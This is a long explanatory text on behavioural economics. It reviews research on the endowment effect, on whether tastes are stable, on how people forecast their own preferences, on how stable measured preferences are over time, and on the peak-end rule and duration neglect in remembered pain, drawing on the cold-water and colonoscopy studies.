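In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), Plott and Zeiler conceded that their abstract might have misled readers about the lotteries. They argued that the lottery rounds were only for training and that the participants had been confused. In the new experiment, 28 per cent of people named an irrational price for a "lottery" that paid 20 pence for certain. Sellers were more likely than buyers to value a lottery at its top prize or above, while buyers were more likely to value it at its lowest prize or below. Plott and Zeiler conjectured that people expect a lottery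 to pay well when they are selling it and badly when they are buying it, which would produce a gap without loss aversion. Only about 13 per cent of the valuations in the new experiment were so extreme, so this may not explain the whole gap.

Isoni and his colleagues suggested that the gap for mugs had disappeared because participants received cash at the start and spent it more freely than their own money. Plott and Zeiler replied that their critics had not run the obvious test, which was to repeat the 1990 experiment with a cash payment added.

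The more basic problem is that the gap for mugs does not always disappear. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's result. (This is Dietmar Fehr, not the Ernst Fehr who studied inequality.) Owners still asked for more than buyers would pay, even among people who had made no plainly bad choices in the practice rounds. The researchers found the same gap with USB sticks.

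Knetsch had also checked in 1989 that his participants understood the procedure. Before a second experiment, he asked 80 students a practice question, which all but 14 got right, and then explained the answer. Those who started with chocolate bars still valued them at about $1.83 each, while those who started with money valued them at 90 cents. Misunderstanding probably makes the gap larger in some experiments, but correcting it does not reliably eliminate the gap.

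### Experienced dealers

The best evidence that markets correct this behaviour comes from the economist John List, who repeated Knetsch's experiment at a sports card show in the early 2000s. He gave people one of two collectibles of similar value, then offered to exchange it for the other. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what they had, but experienced dealers showed little sign of the endowment effect.

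Kahneman and colleagues could have predicted this, because they did not expect people to mind parting with goods they hold for resale. A shopkeeper does not feel a loss when he sells a pair of shoes. But List later found that experienced traders were also willing to exchange mugs and chocolate bars, which they did not deal in. They seemed to have acquired a general habit of trading.

A market could produce such people through experience or selection. Someone who trades every week may stop thinking of each sale as a loss, but someone who hates to part with things is also unlikely to become a dealer. Comparing dealers with collectors cannot distinguish between these explanations. Students at Cornell learned very little over four rounds of trading, so if experience changes people, it probably takes more than one afternoon of trading.

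Even if people do learn from markets, they learn some things much better than others. Thaler points out that most households learn how much milk to buy because they buy it about twice a week, but few people buy enough cars to become good at buying them. Defenders of the standard model expect people to stop making mistakes when the stakes are high and they have a chance to learn, but these two conditions seldom occur together.

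Experienced dealers also can't easily correct everyone else's behaviour, because a collector can refuse to sell a card even at a good price. List's finding is therefore a good defence of the standard model for professional traders, but a weaker one for people selling the house they live in.

Another possible explanation is that people judge losses against what they expect to have, rather than what they own. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed this idea in 2006, and it fits the dealers well, since a dealer expects to sell what he has. But in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* (2011), Heffetz and List treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely participants were to own each, and found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect.

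### Whether loss aversion is the cause

If loss aversion explains the gap between buying and selling prices, the two should rise and fall together. Someone who would pay $2 for a lottery ticket should ask about $4 for it, and someone who would pay $4 should ask about $8. People who are more averse to losses in other choices should also have larger gaps.

In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this with lotteries in four representative surveys of 4,000 American adults, who could earn real money. Owners again wanted more than buyers would pay, but the gap had little to do with how averse people were to losses in risky choices. People's buying and selling prices were at best weakly correlated. In an earlier version with 3,000 people, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*,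 the correlation was slightly negative. In published experiments with students, it was only about 0.15 to 0.2.

These results are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, but they concern lotteries, and people may feel differently about losing a mug than about losing a bet. Some smaller studies have found a larger endowment effect in people who are more averse to losses.

Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick propose one of several other explanations in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*. They suggest that owners hold out because they dislike a bad deal, not because losing the good pains them. On this view, a student who knows that his mug costs $6 in the shop will refuse $4 even if he hardly wants the mug. This could account for many of the selling prices in 1990, but it fits Knetsch's exchanges less well. His mugs cost $4.95 and the chocolate about $6, so mug owners would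 have got the better deal by swapping, yet 89 per cent refused.

Lunn and Lunn compared the valuations of sellers, buyers and choosers and found that their ratios varied in a way that loss aversion does not predict. People who placed a low value on the good asked proportionally more as sellers, and people who placed a high value on it offered proportionally less as buyers. Both patterns would make sense if people expected further chances to trade and were holding out for a better price. This is a reason to suspect bargaining habits again, although such habits did not stop people from trading tokens.

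Handling the good may matter too. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd (2025), in *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?*, point out that experimenters usually hand the good to sellers but not to buyers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of touching it from the effect of owning it. Kahneman and colleagues had the impression from informal trials that the endowment effect was more consistent when people held the good. At Cornell, though, buyers also examined a mug, so touch is unlikely to explain the whole difference there.

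Reviewers disagree about what this research shows. Ericson and Fuster, in *The Endowment Effect*, still consider loss aversion the leading explanation. Zeiler, who catalogued more than 150 studies, thinks that no theory should be called the leading one and that the effect is too unstable to support general claims. She was defending a position she had helped to create, but the conflicting results with mugs give her some support. List takes a middle view in *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem* (2020), writing that later work has confirmed some of the 1990 conclusions and refuted others.

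### A towel or a notebook

One of the best recent tests, Fehr and Kübler's *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (2022), took place in people's homes. It used a long-running German survey that gives households a small gift at each interview. Interviewers handed out either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, chosen at random and each worth about 5 euros. At the end of the interview, people could exchange their gift for the other one. The interviewers followed procedures that Plott and Zeiler had recommended.

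Half of the roughly 2,800 people should have wanted to trade, because half should have received the item they liked less. Only 32 per cent traded (38 per cent of those with a towel and 28 per cent of those with a notebook). The effect was smaller than among Knetsch's students but still substantial, and these people came from the general population and had no reason to think anyone was testing their rationality. Telling people at the start that they could trade later made no difference, which is further evidence against the idea that expectations set the reference point.

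As in the American surveys, willingness to trade was unrelated to loss aversion in risky choices. But people who gave up their gift were more likely to own shares and to move house within Germany the following year. Fehr and Kübler suggest that these decisions also require people to part with something they have, such as a familiar neighbourhood or money in the bank.

Richer people were less willing to trade, and people traded more just before payday than just after. Dietmar Fehr and other colleagues had found a similar pattern among small farmers in Zambia, who traded more when they were short of money. People may therefore be reluctant to trade partly because little is at stake for them. If so, experiments with cheap mugs and financially comfortable students could overstate how often reluctance prevents trades that matter a great deal to the owner.

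## Tastes over time: predicting what one will enjoy

People can come to value a mug more within minutes of getting it. Other tastes change over months or years, as when someone learns to like opera or tires of a favourite food. A rational person can allow for such changes if she predicts them. But some economists have denied that tastes change at all.

### A fixed taste for music

The best-known denial that tastes change comes from Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They therefore argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes. They thought that attributing it to a change of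 taste only disguised a failure to explain it.

Stigler and Becker's main example was the economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They answered that people want appreciation of music rather than hours of it. People produce this appreciation from time and skill, and listening builds the skill.

Suppose a woman values her time at $20 an hour and at first gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of Mozart, so a unit costs her $20. After a year of practice she gets two units from an hour, and the cost falls to $10. Her tastes don't change. If she wants three units a week at $20 and eight at $10, she will go from three hours of listening to four. If she wants only five units at $10, she will cut back to two and a half hours. The theory predicts more listening only when the demand for appreciation responds strongly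 to its price.

With heroin, by contrast, the price of euphoria rises, because each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses bring. A user who once got four units of euphoria from four doses may later get only half a unit from each dose. If he still wants three units at the higher price, he will need six doses. He then uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, although his taste for euphoria has not changed.

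Stigler and Becker treated advertising and fashion in the same way. An advertisement for jewellery persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that the jewellery will bring them the prestige they already wanted. They also explained why older people adapt more slowly to a changing society without assuming that they are set in their ways. Learning new habits takes effort, and older people have fewer years to benefit from it.

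This is ingenious, but it keeps tastes fixed partly by redefining them. Most people would say that the woman's taste for Mozart had changed, and nobody can measure units of appreciation separately from her behaviour. Stigler and Becker admitted that they could not prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by the explanations it produced. Even if they are right that the change is one of skill rather than taste, someone deciding whether to take up opera or heroin still needs to know how she will respond to it later.

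### Addicts who plan ahead

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) assumed that people know what they will enjoy later. In their theory, someone is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now will lead her to consume more later. She considers its full price, which is the shop price plus the value she puts on its later effects. If a $1 drink will eventually do her $2 worth of harm, its full price is $3. If she is impatient and counts that harm at a tenth of its size, the full price is only $1.20. Impatient people are therefore more likely to become addicted to harmful goods.

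The theory also explains some familiar facts about addiction. For a strongly addictive good, there can be a threshold of past consumption below which a person's use dwindles to nothing and above which it grows. Few people then keep consuming small amounts, which fits the pattern for cigarettes and cocaine. A divorce or a lost job can push someone over the threshold and start an addiction that outlasts the crisis. In the theory, people also have to end strong addictions abruptly, by going "cold turkey".

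Becker had changed his position since 1977. He and Stigler had claimed that differences in taste explained no significant behaviour, and that stable preferences, applied consistently, ruled out preferring the present to the future. Becker and Murphy let people differ in this preference and used the difference to explain why some become addicts and others don't.

In "A Theory of Rational Addiction", Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described their concept of rationality as weak because it allows people to discount the future heavily. Their theory covers an addict who cares little about future withdrawal, but not one who wrongly expects it to be mild. Kahneman objected that the theory assumed "extraordinary feats of hedonic prediction", meaning predictions of pleasure and pain.

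Economists have tested the theory of rational addiction by checking whether smokers look ahead. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, showed that such evidence cannot settle whether the theory is right, because a version in which smokers have inconsistent preferences over time also predicts forward-looking behaviour. The two versions have very different policy implications, because smokers with inconsistent preferences harm their future selves in ways they would not endorse. Gruber and Koszegi estimated that the best tax on a pack of cigarettes was at least a dollar higher under their version than under the original.

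### Changing and failing to foresee it

A person whose tastes change can still be rational, even though the change violates the assumption of stable tastes in its everyday sense. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, give the example of someone who avoids crack because she foresees what addiction would do to her. If she failed to foresee this, the error would be in her beliefs.

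A Bayesian can be wrong about the future and still be coherent. But someone who repeats the same error in situations she has met hundreds of times is not learning from evidence as a Bayesian should. Her choices may also fail to give her what she enjoys, even if her preferences are consistent each time she chooses.

In 1992, Kahneman and the psychologist Jackie Snell tested whether people could predict changes in their own tastes over eight days. Each day, participants had a helping of yoghurt or their favourite ice cream and listened to the same piece of music. They predicted how their liking would change, then rated it as they went along. The predictions had little or no correlation with the actual changes. Participants often expected to tire of the food and music much sooner than they did.

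Chance variation in the ratings may explain some of this failure. A change in liking is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the chance variation in both. Suppose chance accounts for a fifth of the variation in each day's ratings, and ratings on the first and last days correlate at 0.6. Chance then accounts for half of the variation in the measured changes, so even perfect forecasts would correlate with them at only about 0.7. The correlation Kahneman and Snell found was still far below that.

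An economist could also reply that people think harder about heroin than about yoghurt. They probably do, but someone considering heroin for the first time has never experienced addiction, whereas everyone in this study had eaten the same food several days in a row.

### Snacks for next week

People also overestimate how quickly they will tire of things when they choose several at once. In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson let students pick snacks for three weekly classes. Among those who chose all three at the start, 64 per cent picked a different snack for each week, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose each snack on the day.

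Choosing a variety of snacks may be sensible for someone who is unsure what she will like. *Is variety the spice of life* discusses another explanation, that people imagine eating the snacks close together and forget the week between them. This fits an experiment by Daniel Read and George Loewenstein, in which drawing attention to the interval was enough to reduce the demand for variety.

Present hunger can mislead people too. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) let 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam choose a free snack for delivery a week later, either fruit or something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. They all knew at which of these times their snack would arrive. When the researchers returned, they pretended not to know what anyone had chosen and let everyone choose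 again. The last column of the table follows from the shares who changed their minds.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Chose an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 42% | 82% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | 70% |

The employees took account of how hungry they would be, but they were also swayed by how hungry they were already. Economists call this projection bias. Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave it a formula in 2003:

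predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Someone who predicts perfectly has an α of 0, and someone who assumes that her tastes will stay as they are now has an α of 1. The snack choices allow a rough estimate of α. People who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon would have picked unhealthy snacks 78 per cent of the time if they had predicted perfectly, and 26 per cent if they had ignored their future hunger. They actually picked them 56 per cent of the time, which is 22 points below perfect prediction out of a possible 52, so α is about 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for hungry people choosing for after lunch.

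Projection bias cannot explain why all four groups chose more unhealthy snacks on the day than they had in advance. People who were hungry both times could use their current appetite to predict what they would want, yet they too chose more unhealthy snacks on the day. Across the four groups, about 70 of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

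Read and van Leeuwen explained this by the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. Suppose a piece of fruit brings 25 units of utility at once and 200 later, while a chocolate bar brings 100 at once and 100 later, and people count anything delayed at half its value. If eaten now, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. If eaten next week, all the utility is delayed, so the fruit is worth 112.5 today and the chocolate 100.

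A person can foresee that her tastes will change. Ulysses knew that the Sirens would change what he wanted, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. His tastes were inconsistent over time, but his prediction was correct. By contrast, the hungry employee choosing a snack for after lunch may stick to her plan, but she has misjudged how hungry she will be when she eats it.

### Predicting one's own price

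Loewenstein and Adler tested whether people foresee the endowment effect. They showed students a mug and asked some of them to imagine owning it and say at what prices they would sell it. Everyone then received a mug and could sell it for real money.

| University | Predicted selling price | Same students' actual price | Actual price of students who made no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | $3.73 | $5.40 | $6.46 |
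| Pittsburgh | $3.27 | $4.56 | $4.98 |

Because the students had no incentive to predict carefully, Loewenstein and Adler ran a second experiment with 106 executives on courses at Northwestern University. Before a coin toss for a mug, some executives named a selling price that would apply if they won. Their prices averaged $4.16. Executives who already had a mug wanted $5.96, and those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $4.05. The first group therefore anticipated only 11 cents of the $1.91 that ownership added. On the same scale as α, the bias was 0.94, more than twice the bias with the snacks.

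The second experiment has its own weakness, because a binding price is a decision as well as a forecast. Someone who thinks it silly to get attached to a mug might deliberately commit herself to a low price. After the coin toss, 17 of the 34 winners would have liked to raise their price and only three to lower it, which shows that these winners changed their minds but not that the change surprised them. The first experiment is better evidence on this point because the students could still choose freely after making their predictions.

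People are oddly bad at predicting how attached they will become to a possession, given how many things they have owned. Loewenstein and Adler suggest that they get little chance to learn. In an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Loewenstein, owners did not rank an object any higher than before they owned it, and showed their attachment only when they had to consider giving it up. People seldom have to part with something they have just acquired, and by the time they do, they may have forgotten how little they would once have paid for it.

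### Tenure and California

People make similar errors about much bigger events. In 1998 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be if their university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these forecasts with the happiness of former assistant professors whose tenure had been decided. The forecasters greatly overestimated how much the decision would affect their happiness. Gilbert attributed errors about bad news partly to "immune neglect", a failure to anticipate how well people talk themselves into feeling better after a disappointment.

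The researchers compared the forecasts of one group of professors with the measured happiness of another, and the groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, people who cared less about tenure may have been more willing to answer questions about being denied it.

David Schkade and Kahneman proposed another source of error, also in 1998. They asked large samples of students in southern California and the Midwest to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of someone like themselves in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but both groups expected Californians to be happier, mostly because of the climate and the cultural opportunities. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion. Anyone who compares two places concentrates on what differs between them, but the people who live in either one spend most of their time thinking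 about other things.

The result depends on students in both regions using the rating scale the same way. A Californian who calls her life "satisfactory" may be comparing it with other Californians' lives, in which case she could be happier than a Midwesterner who gives the same answer.

### How researchers ask the question

In 2012 the psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that much of the error in forecasts of feelings came from how the questions were worded. A researcher might ask how happy someone will be in general if her candidate loses an election. Because the question mentions the election, she reasonably takes it to mean how happy she will be about the result. Weeks later the researcher asks how happy she is in general, and she reports her overall mood. Her forecast looks exaggerated because she has answered two different questions. When Levine's team asked about feelings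 toward the event both times, the forecasts were considerably more accurate.

Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies without this ambiguity had found the same exaggeration. The criticism seems to apply to ratings of general happiness, as in the tenure study, but not to the snack or mug studies, where the researchers recorded choices and prices.

The California study is harder to classify. A critic could say that the question produced the result, because asking about a region makes people think about its weather. But someone deciding whether to move to California is also thinking about California, so she may well make the same mistake even if no researcher asks her about it.

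### How stable preferences are when measured

The preferences that economists usually model, such as attitudes to risk, patience and generosity, might be steadier than a liking for yoghurt. Researchers measure how stable these preferences are by testing the same people more than once and correlating their scores. A high correlation means that people keep their place relative to one another, even if the whole group has become more cautious or generous.

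The largest study of risk, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things such as smoking or drinking, and only 0.25 when they chose between gambles or did similar tasks.

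With a reliability of 0.25, two tests would correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed between them. The low correlation is therefore poor evidence that tastes change. But the low reliability is also a problem for economists, because they have traditionally preferred such tasks to asking people about themselves.

The measures also give inconsistent rankings of who likes risk. The average correlation between two of them was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or less. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had found a general and stable factor behind 39 measures. If such a factor exists, a single choice between gambles reveals very little about a person's level of it.

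Generosity looks fairly stable when researchers measure it with several decisions. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*, asked 1,009 Americans to make six choices about dividing money with a stranger. Among those still taking part, the rank correlation with their first scores was 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. People were steadier in whether they considered the stranger at all than in exactly how much they gave. The combined score from the six choices was much more stable than choices in a single dictator game, though less stable than most personality traits.

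Results from outside rich countries conflict. *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* reports a strong correlation between people's voluntary contributions in four experiments in Vietnam from 2005 to 2011. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, found that over almost a decade, people in rural Paraguay gave quite stable answers to survey questions about social preferences, but their choices in experiments on risk, patience and generosity were not stable.

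Evidence on patience is more scattered. According to the review *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, people's willingness to wait for money is about as stable over a year as their personality. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* tested the same people three times and reports lower correlations between the tests, from 0.52 to 0.59.

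Individuals' preferences can change even when the average stays steady. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, surveyed the same people three times between 2013 and 2015. The group's answers hardly changed on average, but individuals' answers often did. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) describes a study that tested 2,266 people daily during 2020. Their patience and aversion to risk shifted from day to day, along with the number of Covid-19 patients entering hospital, although comparisons between whole waves of the survey suggested stability. A steady average may be enough for an economist to predict how much a country will save, but it is less help to someone taking out a thirty-year mortgage, who has to guess how her own preferences will change.

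## Perceived and real interest: choosing the longer pain

In 1993 Kahneman and three colleagues reported that most people who had been through two painful trials chose to repeat the one with more pain. Having experienced both, they should have been better able to choose than people who could only imagine them. Judging that they chose badly requires a standard outside their preferences. Kahneman spent years developing such a standard, though he later came to doubt it.

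### Two toasters

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues add remembered utility and total utility to the pair introduced earlier, decision utility and experienced utility.

| Kind | Meaning | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | The weight an outcome has in a choice | Infer it from what people choose or would pay |
| Experienced utility | The pleasure or pain an outcome brings while it lasts | Ask people how they feel from moment to moment |
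| Remembered utility | A person's later overall judgement of an experience | Ask afterwards |
| Total utility | The value of the whole experience, counting every moment | Calculate it from the record of moments |

They illustrate the difference with a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One toaster works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that he did not mind the shocks.

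The man breaks no rule of rational choice. He is indifferent every morning, and he would always accept a penny to use the faulty toaster. Tests of consistency therefore cannot reveal what is wrong.

Consistent preferences need not serve a person's interest. If any person who obeys the rules of expected utility has all his preferences reversed, so that he prefers B wherever he used to prefer A, his new preferences are still complete and transitive. He still maximises expected utility, with −u in place of u. If he used to choose whatever was best for him, he now chooses whatever is worst, and he still passes every test of consistency.

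An economist could fairly reply that the amnesiac merely lacks information and would avoid the faulty toaster if someone warned him. Standard theory allows for such ignorance, but the reply is less convincing when the chooser remembers both experiences.

### A hand in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues gave 32 male students two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. The warmer water still hurt, but most students found it distinctly less painful. Half of the students had the short trial first.

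The students expected a third trial. Seven minutes after the second, the experimenter asked each of them which of the first two he wanted to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

During both trials the students used a dial to rate their pain from 0 to 14. The table gives averages, based on the assumption that the pain peaked at the end of the first minute and then fell steadily.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
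|---|---|---|
| Pain after 60 seconds | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Pain at the end | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Average of worst and final pain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Pain after the first minute (points × seconds) | 0 | about 210 |

The last figure is the average pain in the final half-minute, about 7 points, multiplied by 30 seconds. On the same assumption, the first minute added up to at most about 500 units, so the long trial involved at least 40% more pain than the short one.

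Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students had judged each trial mainly by its worst and final moments, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. Under this rule the long trial had a lower pain score than the short one, 7.0 against 8.4. The rule also predicts fairly well who chose which trial. Of the 21 students whose pain fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. For the other 11 the pain hardly changed, so the rule gives the two trials about the same score, and only five chose the long one.

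Seventeen of the 32 students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, nine thought there was no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. Their beliefs about length had little to do with their choices. They nearly always chose the trial that they remembered as less uncomfortable. Most also said, wrongly, that the long trial had been less cold at its coldest. One student, after comparing the lengths, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

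The first group had only 32 students, but the result held in a second group of 37, of whom 24 chose the long trial. The second group did not use the dial, so the dial cannot have produced the effect by drawing attention to particular moments. The students all took their hands out as soon as they could, and in interviews nobody expressed a wish to endure more pain, so they were not trying to prove how tough they were.

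Economists often expect people to correct such errors with practice. Kahneman and Charles Schreiber tested this with unpleasant noises, which they could repeat more often than cold water. When choosing which sound to hear again, participants preferred a ten-second noise followed by four quieter but still unpleasant seconds to the ten-second noise alone. The pattern held throughout a series of ten choices, five of which were between a longer and a shorter sound.

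People rarely make the mistake when they see the options side by side. Kahneman and Carol Varey found that people who compared written descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. Similarly, everyone avoided the worse pair of gambles once Tversky and Kahneman had added up the amounts. The students in the cold-water experiment, however, were comparing two memories, neither of which included the total pain of the trial.

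### Peaks, ends and averages

The peak-end rule is easy to confuse with duration neglect. Under the peak-end rule, people judge an experience by its worst (or best) moment and its last. Duration neglect means that an experience's length has little effect on their judgment. Someone could neglect duration without following the peak-end rule, for instance by averaging all the moments.

Varey and Kahneman showed people discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. People thought an experience rated 2, 5, 8 and 4 was much less unpleasant than one rated 2, 5 and 8, even though it lasted five minutes longer.

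| Way of judging | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

Adding up the discomfort makes the longer experience seem worse. Averaging the discomfort over the whole experience makes the longer one seem somewhat better, and averaging only the worst and final moments, as in the peak-end rule, makes it seem much better.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested the two claims with 16 film clips, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. The average of viewers' peak and final feelings correlated with their later judgements at 0.77 for the pleasant clips and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for this average, the length of a clip made almost no difference to the judgements.

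Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier, a doctor in Toronto, found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients rated their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain they had experienced. This later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst and final ratings, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. Doctors' opinions about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted.

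*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether changing the end of a procedure would change their memories of it, which a correlation among patients cannot show. For half of the patients, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This prolonged the procedure but made its final moments less painful.

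| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending reduced remembered discomfort by about a tenth. But the trial differed from the cold-water experiment in more than size. Total pain, calculated as average pain times length, was about 99 units for the standard procedure and 97 for the extended one. The extra pain was evidently too small to show up against the ordinary differences between patients. The patients also never had to choose between two procedures they had experienced.

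The trial supports duration neglect better than the peak-end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes and only 0.10 with duration.

Later findings are similar. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect. However, the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Researchers have trouble separating these explanations because an experience with a bad peak usually has a bad average too.

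In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) studied 1,889 people, mostly in Germany, who reported their feelings several times a day for four weeks and then judged their happiness overall. Peaks and ends influenced these judgements beyond what the average explained. But the size of the effect depended on the wording of the question, and a person's best or last week mattered more than any single moment.

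The rule also has exceptions. It implies that people will be less pleased with an excellent gift followed by a modest one than with the excellent gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) found no such effect in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. According to earlier research cited in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, people judge an ordinary day mainly by how it felt on average and largely ignore how it ended. The influence of peaks and ends also seems to fade after three to seven weeks.

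Kahneman's argument about choice can hold despite these exceptions, because it depends more on duration neglect than on the exact formula. Someone who judges painful experiences by their average intensity, and so ignores how long they lasted, will also sometimes choose to suffer for longer.

### When moments add up

Whether the long trial was worse depends on how one values a whole experience. In the 1997 article, Kahneman and colleagues began with instant utility, a number for each moment that is positive for pleasure, negative for pain and zero for a neutral feeling. They then proposed three conditions for total utility:

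- Adding a neutral period to an experience does not change its total utility.
- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total utility raises the total for the whole.

They proved that, given a technical assumption about continuity, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and is zero at zero. In practice, this means converting each moment's rating with v and adding up the results.

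The conversion matters because a pain rated 8 may be more than four times as bad as a pain rated 2. Adding up the ratings gives 20 for ten minutes at 2 and 16 for two minutes at 8, which makes the first experience worse. But if a pain rated 8 is ten times as bad as one rated 2, the second experience is twice as bad as the first. Researchers can add up the ratings without converting them only if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in pain. The figure of 210 units for the cold water relies on that assumption.

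The conclusion that the long trial was worse follows from the conditions above. By the first condition, adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial does not change the total. If those seconds are made painful instead, the total cannot rise, by the second condition, and must fall, by the third, if half a minute of that pain is worse than half a minute of feeling nothing. The argument assumes only that the first minute hurt equally in both trials, as the students' ratings suggest.

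Fredrickson and Kahneman defended adding up pain over time with the example of a course of painful daily injections. Each injection adds to the total, so nine involve more pain than seven. A patient who gets used to the needle may suffer less from the ninth injection than from the first, but her rating of the ninth will already reflect that.

Kahneman and colleagues gave the same answer to a more general objection, that the parts of a day are not independent. Whether someone would enjoy a strenuous walk in the afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They replied that if the tennis has tired her, the moments of her walk will get lower ratings, so the total already includes the tennis's effect.

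The theory also gives a minute of pain the same weight whenever it occurs. Most economists consider it rational to give less weight to the future, but they are thinking of a person making a decision, for whom some outcomes are near and others distant. Total utility is not measured from any one moment, and an hour of toothache next year will hurt as much as the same hour today.

### Whether the students made a mistake

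In *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption*, Kahneman accepted that the more painful option is not always the worse choice, because the additional pain may change what the person feels afterwards, through relief, an afterglow or the effect of remembering the experience.

Relief does not explain the students' choice, because they felt more of it after the short trial. Memory is a more serious possibility, because people have to live with their memories. Suppose that remembering the short trial was half a point more unpleasant than remembering the long one. The better memory would make up for 210 units of pain after 420 seconds, or seven minutes, of remembering. Few people will spend that long thinking about a hand in cold water. But a woman who had a frightening labour may think about it for many hours, so a gentler ending could easily be worth some extra pain to her.

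Kahneman and colleagues did not think the students were making this trade. Nobody mentioned any advantage of the long trial. They also doubted that the students who chose it would have kept their hands in the water if someone had offered them a towel after 60 seconds. If that is right, these students would have preferred the short trial while they were in the water and the long one when they looked back. Their choice alone cannot show which preference deserves more weight.

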